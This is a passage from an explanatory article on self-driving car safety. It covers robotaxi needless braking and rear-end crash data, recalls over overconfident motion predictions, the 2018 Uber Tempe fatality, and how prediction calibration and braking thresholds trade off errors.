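| Zoox, San Francisco, April 2024 | A motorcyclist crossing the lane behind it | Prediction |
| Cruise, the three crashes reported by December 2022 | A road user approaching fast from behind | Prediction, or sensing at close range |
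| Zoox, Las Vegas, April 2024 | A cyclist beside the car | Overcaution in prediction or planning |
| Zoox test drives | Road debris that did not exist | Perception |
| Driverless Waymo, between August 2025 and March 2026 | A possible emergency vehicle nearby | Perception, if there was no such vehicle |
| "Nogo" events on test drives | An internal problem | Shutdown of the ADS |
| Waymo test drive, Phoenix, 2025 | Unknown | Unexplained |

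In a "nogo" event, the ADS shuts down completely because of an internal problem. This can happen without any error in predicting other traffic, but the driver behind faces the same sudden stop.

Prediction errors may have caused some of the unexplained stops. BGR suggests that the Waymo cars in those incidents may have perceived an obstacle that was not there. But braking for a wrongly predicted event, such as another car cutting in, would look much the same from the driver's seat. Telling the two apart would require the vehicle's log.

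### Who hits whom

Rear-end collisions are the most common type of robotaxi crash. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Of the 1,437 that involved cars and other light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes, and in 97% of these the other vehicle hit the automated one from behind.

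That 97% is weak evidence that robotaxis brake unpredictably, because most of the cars were not braking when the other vehicle hit them. Wiacek's analysis gives the movement of the front car in 411 rear-end crashes in which the ADS was driving.

| Movement of the automated car before impact | No safety driver | Safety driver aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 78% | 68% |
| Moving at a lower, constant speed | 13% | 15% |
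| Decelerating | 9% | 17% |

The cars were slowing down in about 50 of the 411 crashes, or 12%. The share caused by needless braking could be smaller, because some of those cars were slowing normally for a red light or a queue, or larger, because a car that had just braked to a halt for no reason might count as stopped. Cars with safety drivers were slowing down in a larger share of their crashes than cars without them, possibly because their test software was less mature, but the two groups also drove at different times and in different places.

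Understanding AI's review provides more detail about the most serious crashes. It covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was injured or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. These break down as follows:

- 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light.
- 13 happened while it was moving.
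- Six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.
- Four happened after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger.
- One happened when a fast-moving car hit a line of stopped vehicles.

Needless braking is very unlikely to explain the 24 crashes at signs and lights, half of the total, because the Waymo had an obvious reason to be stationary. It is most likely to be a factor in the crashes into moving cars, but some of those involved drivers who were following too closely or not paying attention.

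The review identifies only two crashes that may have followed braking for something that was not there. In one, a Waymo stopped after detecting a possible emergency vehicle. In the other, a Waymo began to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and the company gave no reason. The review relied on the companies' own reports, so needless braking may have contributed to more of the crashes than these two.

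In a separate crash in Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The braking was not needless, though it may have surprised the other driver. A count of rear-end crashes includes both crashes like this one and those that follow a stop caused by a false forecast, so someone has to examine the reason for each stop to tell them apart.

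A Zoox crash from the same months is more relevant to prediction. A Zoox car waiting to turn left braked because a car in the oncoming left-turn lane "accelerated abruptly", and a vehicle behind ran into it. The test driver reported an injury. The ADS may have predicted that the oncoming car would cross its path, but the description doesn't show whether that car would have. If so, the braking might have prevented a worse collision.

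The driver behind usually bears most of the blame for a rear-end crash, since that driver is supposed to leave enough room to stop, but the car in front can contribute too. NHTSA concluded that Cruise and Zoox vehicles had contributed to crashes in which other road users ran into them.

### Comparison with human drivers

A comparison with human drivers needs the number of crashes per mile, because one type of crash can become a larger share of all crashes even as crashes become rarer. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Waymo cars covered about 50 million miles and the human drivers about 222 billion. Both figures exclude freeways,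 which Waymo did not use without a driver at the time.

Comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, 159 met or might have met this standard. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of those 159.

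Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

The results for two-vehicle rear-end crashes bear more directly on braking.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
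|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle in two crashes and were rear-ended in 13. The imbalance is large mainly because Waymo cars rarely ran into anyone. Being rear-ended made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, even though Waymo cars were probably rear-ended less often per mile than human drivers were.

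The 40% difference is uncertain because it comes from only 13 crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 65% below the human drivers' rate to 3% above it. The study therefore gives no sign that Waymo's braking made rear impacts more common than for human drivers, but it does not establish that they were less common.

Even a clearly lower rate would not show that the cars never braked needlessly. If needless braking had caused two of the 13 crashes, the rate without them would have been 0.22 per million miles instead of 0.26, a difference far too small to detect in a sample this size.

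Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated vehicle might have been the main contributor to each crash. Across all companies, 53 rear-end crashes met or might have met the reporting standard. The automated vehicle ran into another vehicle in three of them, but it was or might have been the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, it may have been the main contributor without hitting another vehicle. The study does not give the reason in each case, and sudden braking is only one possibility.

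These figures largely exclude the motorcycle crashes that led to the Zoox recall. Teoh and colleagues put any crash involving a motorcyclist or cyclist in a separate category, so a motorcycle hitting the back of a car does not count as a rear-end crash. Waymo had only one motorcyclist crash that met the reporting standard, too few for a useful comparison. The comparison also leaves out cars with safety drivers, such as those in Zoox's two April 2024 crashes and in the three crashes that prompted the Cruise investigation. The figures also exclude injuries from braking without a collision.

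The 68% figure doesn't measure the safety of Cruise or Zoox. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that this makes it impossible to know how often the other companies' cars crash. The mix of crash types can't substitute for a crash rate. Rear-end crashes made up 17% of the driverless Cruise crashes that met the reporting standard and 30% of Waymo's, although Cruise recalled its fleet for unexpected braking. A company whose cars have many other kinds of crash can have a small share of rear-end crashes even if its cars often brake needlessly.

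More recently, Waymo has reported 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, so the figure includes those in which someone hit a Waymo from behind. Any serious crashes that needless braking caused were therefore too few to cancel out the reductions elsewhere. The figure is less informative about crashes further back in a line of traffic, where no vehicle touches the Waymo, because the company's cars may not detect all of them. Waymo did report one such crash, in which the vehicle hit was two places behind its car.

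To measure needless braking, researchers would need the vehicle logs for all hard stops, whether or not they ended in a crash. The logs would have to show what the ADS had detected and forecast, what the other road user did next, and how close the following traffic was. NHTSA asked Cruise and five other operators for data on hard braking, but its closing summary gives a count only for Cruise and doesn't separate needless stops from necessary ones.

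## Three crashes caused by confident wrong predictions

Between 2023 and 2025, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox each recalled software after it wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement and the self-driving car hit that vehicle. Nobody was injured, but these recall filings identify prediction as the fault more clearly than the filings on hard braking.

### The bus whose front disappeared

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) contains Cruise's account of the crash:

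1. The bus pulled out from a stop in front of the Cruise car, and the ADS detected both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
3. Shortly afterwards, the bus began to slow down.
4. The ADS wrongly determined that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it.
5. The car began to brake too late.

The car hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and damaged its own front fender, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The company called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

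Braking slightly sooner could have prevented the crash. If the bus was stationary and the car was braking at 6 m/s² when it hit, the car needed another 1.7 metres to stop. Cruise didn't publish the car's speed before it braked, but at 20 mph (9 m/s), braking a fifth of a second sooner would have stopped it in time.

The car wrongly predicted that the front section of the bus was still moving. It usually makes sense to keep predicting the movement of something that has gone out of sight, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. But the two sections of a bus move together, so if the rear slows down, the front must be slowing too. The best evidence against the prediction was the rear section, which the car could still see. Cruise said the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front instead of the actual movement of the rear.

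The ADS should also have become less confident in its forecast once it could no longer detect the front. If, for example, the front was moving at 6 m/s when last detected and the driver then braked at 2 m/s², a constant-speed forecast would place it 1 metre too far ahead after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three.

Cruise updated its whole fleet within two days and said its tests indicated that the problem would not recur. The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise did not explain how the new software treats a hidden front section.

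Cruise described the problem as exceptionally rare. Its cars encountered such buses every day and had driven over a million miles without a driver, with no other collision of this kind. However, the fault entered the software on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven before then don't show how often it occurred. Cruise's simulations of similar encounters are more relevant, and they showed that a collision was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

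### The pickup truck that two cars hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup travelled at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) reports that both impacts happened at low relative speeds. Neither Waymo was carrying riders.

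The pickup's trailing wheels were turned to one side, so it never lined up behind the tow truck as a trailer normally would. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

Waymo did not publish the forecast path. The ADS may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line and clear the lane, or that it would travel in the direction its body was pointing. In the second case, even a small angle between the body and the direction of travel causes a large error. If a vehicle moves at 10 m/s with its body 10 degrees off its direction of travel, a forecast that follows the body places it about 3.5 metres too far to one side after two seconds, which is roughly the width of a lane.

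The pickup's steady movement should have lowered confidence in either forecast. If an ADS made ten forecasts a second and compared each with the pickup's position two seconds later, then after ten seconds behind the pickup it could have checked about 80 forecasts and found the same error in all of them. That would show that the error was persistent, although the 80 errors would not be independent warnings because they share a cause. Waymo did not state how long either car had been behind the pickup, or whether either car braked.

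The attack search in *AdvDO* could not have produced the pickup's movement in this crash. To keep its crafted paths realistic, *AdvDO* allowed a car to move only in the direction of its heading, but the pickup moved at an angle to its heading. A worst-case search that covers only normal driving can miss vehicles that are towed, skidding or damaged.

The second collision suggests a systematic error, because two cars with the same fault failed in the same way within minutes of each other. Cars that share software may keep repeating an error until the developer changes the software or stops the cars, whereas one human driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

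Waymo began releasing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January, without interrupting its ride service to do so. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo said it had tested and validated the fix, but it didn't describe how it had changed the predictor.

### The car that stopped at the edge of the lane

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving in Las Vegas when a passenger car approached its lane from a driveway at a right angle. The robotaxi's automated driving system predicted that the car would continue into the lane. According to Zoox's account, reported by Shepardson, the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi then braked hard and still hit it.

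Zoox told NHTSA that above 40 mph (64 km/h), its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car in this position would proceed. The phrase comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles and doesn't mention the steering.

The robotaxi may have steered right because the other car came from that side and the planner intended to pass behind it. If this inference from Zoox's account is correct, the robotaxi steered towards the place where the other car stopped. The other car never left the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi would probably have missed it by staying in its own lane. As in Cruise's left-turn crash, the response to a wrong forecast put the self-driving car on a collision course.

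The prediction relied on the false assumption that a car edging forwards would keep going. Drivers often creep out of a driveway to get a better view, and they can stop almost immediately. A car moving at 2 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops in half a metre. Its movement is therefore weak evidence of whether it will enter the road, and the predictor should have kept assigning a substantial probability to the car stopping.

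Zoox's descriptions of the other car differ. The filing refers to vehicles that creep forwards, but the company's statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* described the car as "quickly approaching" the lane. Both could be true if the car approached quickly and then slowed to a creep. In that case, the forecast may have been reasonable at first but should have changed when the car slowed.

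Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later, it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds, because it had found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. It then tested a software update in simulation and on supervised cars, and installed it across the fleet by 17 April. Zoox did not describe how the update changed the predictor.

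The filing doesn't explain why speed mattered. A car braking at 6 m/s² takes about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 10 metres from 25 mph, so a slower car might recover from the same wrong forecast. But Zoox linked the overconfidence itself to higher speeds, so the predictor may have behaved differently at those speeds.

### What calibration means

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 lane changes, about 900 of them should happen. If only 700 do, it is overconfident.

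Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 cars that creep out of a driveway enter the road. A predictor that gives each car a 30% probability of entering is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the 300 that enter from the 700 that don't. A more useful predictor would remain calibrated while giving high probabilities to most of the cars that enter and low ones to most of those that stop.

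Good calibration over a whole dataset can also hide severe overconfidence in rare situations. The invented numbers below are for forecasts that all had a probability of 90%.

| Type of vehicle | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 898 | 91% |
| Unusual, such as one towed at an angle | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The predictor looks perfect overall, but it is wrong about eight of the ten unusual vehicles. Developers need to check calibration separately for such groups. This is difficult with few examples, because even a calibrated predictor that gives ten events a 90% probability has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right.

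A single crash can't show that a predictor is overconfident, since events with a 90% probability should fail to happen one time in ten. Zoox described its forecast as too confident. Cruise and Waymo published no probabilities, so overconfidence is an inference in their cases. The inference is fairly strong for the Cruise crash, because the car kept relying on the front of the bus, which it couldn't see, while the visible rear was slowing down.

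### How overconfidence delays braking

A predictor that starts out nearly certain needs more contrary evidence before it changes its forecast. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s and must stop within 15 metres to avoid a bus that is stopping. The car receives a new observation of the bus every tenth of a second. Each observation is twice as likely if the bus is stopping as if it is continuing, so it doubles the odds that the bus is stopping. The planner brakes once it is more likely that the bus is stopping than continuing.

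If the predictor initially gives the bus a 90% chance of continuing, the odds that it will stop are 1 to 9. After four observations, the odds are 16 to 9, and the car brakes. The table shows how the result changes when the starting forecast is more confident.

| Initial probability that the bus continues | Delay before braking | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 s | 11 m | 4.5 m/s² |
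| 99% | 0.7 s | 8 m | 6.3 m/s² |
| 99.9% | 1.0 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

The last figure is slightly more than tyres can normally deliver on a dry road. A more cautious planner would only partly solve the problem. If it braked as soon as the probability of stopping reached 10%, it would react immediately to the 90% forecast, but the 99.9% forecast would still delay it by 0.7 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the predictor uses each observation properly. Cruise's account suggests that its ADS gave too little weight to the slowing rear section. In the example, each observation would then raise the odds by much less than a factor of two, so the delay would be longer even with a modest starting probability.

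### How overconfidence misdirects steering

In the Zoox crash, the wrong forecast affected the robotaxi's direction as well as its speed. Suppose the ADS gives a 95% probability that a creeping car will enter the road, but only 60 of every 100 such cars do. If the robotaxi steers to pass behind the other car, that car will be in the way in 40 cases out of 100, rather than the five predicted.

Slowing down within the lane depends less on the forecast. It gives the robotaxi more time if the other car enters, and delays it by only a few seconds if the other car stops. Steering behind the other car helps only if that car moves on. A planner should therefore need stronger evidence before steering than before slowing gently, but an overconfident predictor makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

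Early, gentle braking also makes a later mistake easier to correct. Slowing from 18 to 14 m/s cuts a car's stopping distance at 6 m/s² from 27 to about 16 metres. But it also causes more needless slowing, and Zoox had already filed a recall over needless braking in March 2025. Methods that plan under uncertainty try to balance shorter stopping distances against needless slowing.

### Similar recalls in 2026

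The closest match in 2026 is a recall by Avride, which offers self-driving rides through Uber in Dallas. In May, NHTSA began investigating 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for vehicles that entered their lane. The agency wrote that this behavior might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness".

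Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the automated driving system could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Each car had a human operator in the driver's seat, but the manoeuvres could leave the operator too little time to intervene.

Avride's wording resembles Zoox's, but it describes manoeuvres and doesn't mention prediction. A car might cut in front of another because it failed to detect the other car, predicted its movement wrongly or left too small a margin. Avride's updates restricted sideways manoeuvres and prevented lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. These restrictions can help even if the predictor remains overconfident, but not when the software misses the conflict.

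One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls involved almost the opposite error to Cruise's bus crash. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and it moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed the officer's directions before losing sight of them.

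Cruise's ADS relied too much on its forecast for the hidden part of the bus, while Waymo's apparently gave too little weight to an instruction from someone no longer in view. A simple rule for how long to rely on information about hidden objects would not fix both problems, because a bus can start braking within a second of disappearing from view, but an officer's order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it.

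Other recalls that year concerned failures to recognise conditions on the road, which better forecasts of other vehicles' paths would not directly fix. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Zoox recalled software on 105 robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

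A completed software update doesn't guarantee that a problem is solved. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo had fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. School buses are common enough for a faulty fix to show up on the road within months, but a pickup towed at an angle is so rare that developers would have to test a fix mainly through simulation and staged tests.

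## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe and the suppression of hard braking

Uber tried to prevent needless braking in its self-driving test cars by making the software wait one second before an emergency stop, years before the Cruise and Zoox recalls over the same problem. On 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

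The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 pm, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system was travelling north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with one operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead.

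The table follows the car's log. The last column applies the stopping formula v²/(2d) to the speeds and distances in the NTSB's report.

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
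| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | 3 to 4 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | 4 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8 to 9 m/s² |
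| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Impossible |

The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from its recent movement and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The ADS assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

Whenever the ADS reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a newly detected object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move parallel to the car, although she was walking steadily across the road.

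The ADS could have forecast her path without classifying her correctly. The positions in the report imply that she was walking at about 1.7 m/s. She entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car could still have stopped with ordinary braking. Extending her movement in a straight line from there would have correctly placed her at the edge of the car's lane 2.4 seconds later.

Even if the ADS had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still forecast a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

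At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. Herzberg was walking to the right, so the planned path led towards where she was going, as in Zoox's driveway crash. Within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible, and the ADS detected an emergency.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration builds up. In an emergency, the ADS followed this procedure:

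1. It held back any braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The ADS gave the operator no alert at this stage.
2. If the hazard remained and braking within both limits could still prevent the collision, it braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

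In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before, when the alert sounded. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The second step could rarely have helped. If stopping already requires a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², it requires even more after another second of travel, unless the obstacle moves away or the ADS had misjudged the danger.

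The suppression removed the last chance to reduce the impact speed, but Uber's jerk limit would have kept the reduction small anyway. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. If the ADS had started braking at once within its limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. The car had already lost more than four seconds to wrong forecasts, far more than it lost to the suppression.

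### Why Uber suppressed hard braking

Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. In an internal email from late 2017, obtained by Business Insider, engineers wrote that emergency manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions".

Uber had some reason to worry about its cars being hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed needless braking. In the later fleet data, many such crashes happened when a self-driving car had stopped for a good reason.

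Business Insider also describes a commercial motive. Two days before the engineers' email, a product document had set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration. Employees said that managers wanted a smooth ride to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Several people said that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles, which Uber denied. Much of this account comes from unnamed current and former employees. The commercial motive is compatible with the safety one, because fewer false alarms would make the ride smoother and reduce the danger to following traffic.

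*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (Templeton, 2018) argues that a developer could get away with tuning a prototype this way if its safety drivers were good, because an attentive driver would notice a pedestrian earlier than the software and brake more gently. Uber's design therefore depended heavily on the safety driver.

### The operator and the missing safeguards

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor both the road and the ADS as the probable cause of the crash, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. An alert at the start of the suppression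 would have given her only 1.2 seconds.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was also off, because Uber had it switch off whenever the ADS was driving. According to Fortune (2018), which reported on the NTSB's preliminary findings, this was to reduce "erratic behavior". The final report gives two technical reasons: the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

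Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's ADS recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the results are better than the system's listed maximum speed reduction of 28 mph for pedestrians would suggest. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a test track with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

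The NTSB traced the weak supervision to Uber's safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Its few reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

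Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the division, emailed executives that its cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that backup drivers lacked proper training, according to Fortune (2018). The NTSB's list of contributing factors also included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

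### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had made these changes:

- The ADS kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians.
- It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and braked hard even if that would only reduce the severity of a collision.
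- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber also set up a separate safety department. The company removed the suppression gradually, first testing suppression periods shorter than a second, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. But it was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. Stopping within a given distance takes more than three times as much deceleration from 45 mph, the old maximum, as from 25 mph, so a false alarm that caused mild braking in Pittsburgh could have caused an emergency stop in Tempe.

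### When braking has the lower expected cost

Let p be the probability that a predicted conflict is real. If the car doesn't brake and the conflict is real, the cost is C_collision. If it brakes and the conflict is not real, the cost is C_needless, which includes the risk of a crash from behind. In the simplest case, braking prevents the collision and costs nothing when the conflict is real. The comparison of expected harm used for Cruise's left turn then sets p × C_collision against (1 − p) × C_needless, so braking has the lower expected cost when

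p > C_needless/(C_needless + C_collision).

Suppose hitting a pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm, and a needless hard stop on an empty road does 1 unit, through delay and discomfort. The car should then brake hard whenever the probability of a real conflict is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose another car is following closely, and a hard stop has a 20% chance of causing a rear-end crash with a harm of 100 units. This adds 20 units to the expected harm of needless braking, bringing it to 21, and raises the threshold to 21/1,021, or about 2%. If the predictor gives a 1% probability of a conflict, the self-driving car should brake hard on the empty road but not with the other car behind it. The rear-end risk also exists when the pedestrian is real, but including it barely changes the threshold. Templeton likewise suggests that a car should require more certainty before braking hard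 when someone is close behind.

By the same rule, Uber's approach would have made sense with an operator who could be relied on to prevent 99 of every 100 collisions. The expected loss from not braking for a real pedestrian would fall from 1,000 units to 10. With the other car behind, the threshold for braking would be 21/31, or 68%, and the ADS could reasonably leave most emergencies to the operator. If the operator is watching television, the threshold goes back to about 2%. Uber's ADS did not adjust for any of this. Once it had declared an emergency, it held back the brakes for a second, however probable the collision was.

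### Changing the threshold or improving the forecast

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a car has 1,000 encounters in which someone might step into its path, and in 100 of them the person does. Its predictor gives a probability of 2% in 500 encounters, 10% in 400 and 50% in 100, and these probabilities are accurate. A better predictor, whose probabilities are also accurate, gives 0.5% in 800 encounters, 20% in 100 and 76% in 100. The table shows the errors if the car brakes whenever the probability exceeds the threshold.

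| Predictor and threshold | Needless braking | Real conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 5% | 410 | 10 |
| Original, 30% | 50 | 50 |
| Better, 5% | 104 | 4 |
| Better, 30% | 24 | 24 |

With the original predictor, raising the threshold from 5% to 30% prevents 360 needless stops, but the car fails to stop for 40 more people. The better predictor makes fewer errors of both kinds at either threshold.

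A lower threshold would probably have made no difference in Tempe until 1.5 seconds before impact, because none of the logged forecasts placed Herzberg in the car's lane before then. It would probably have made no difference to the overconfident forecasts in the later crashes either.

A better forecast could have made hard braking unnecessary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The car could then have stopped by braking at about 2.6 m/s², which is well below Uber's threshold for an emergency and would have given a driver behind much more time to react.

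## Whether prediction scores forecast safe driving, and how to test the worst case

Uber could check its revised software against the Tempe crash because it had the sensor recording. Developers usually have to judge a new predictor before anything has gone wrong, and researchers mostly rank predictors by displacement error on recorded traffic. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8 centimetres now separate the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard. It is unclear whether gains this small make a car safer.

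### Two forecasts with the same error

A pedestrian stands still on the kerb, 1 metre from the strip of road that a self-driving car is about to pass over. The car is 22.5 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 1.5 seconds. The table compares two wrong forecasts of the pedestrian's position, each off by 1 metre after one second, 2 metres after two seconds and 3 metres after three seconds.

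| Forecast | ADE | FDE | Predicted position when the car arrives | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps back | 2 m | 3 m | 2.5 m from the car's path | None |
| Pedestrian steps forward | 2 m | 3 m | 0.5 m inside the car's path | 5 m/s² |

Only the second forecast makes the car brake. Now suppose the pedestrian does step forward, but the predictor forecasts that they will stand still. The ADE is again 2 metres, but the car fails to slow down for someone who will be in front of it. The same score can therefore result from a harmless error, one that causes needless braking or one that causes late braking.

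### Measuring the effect on the car's plan

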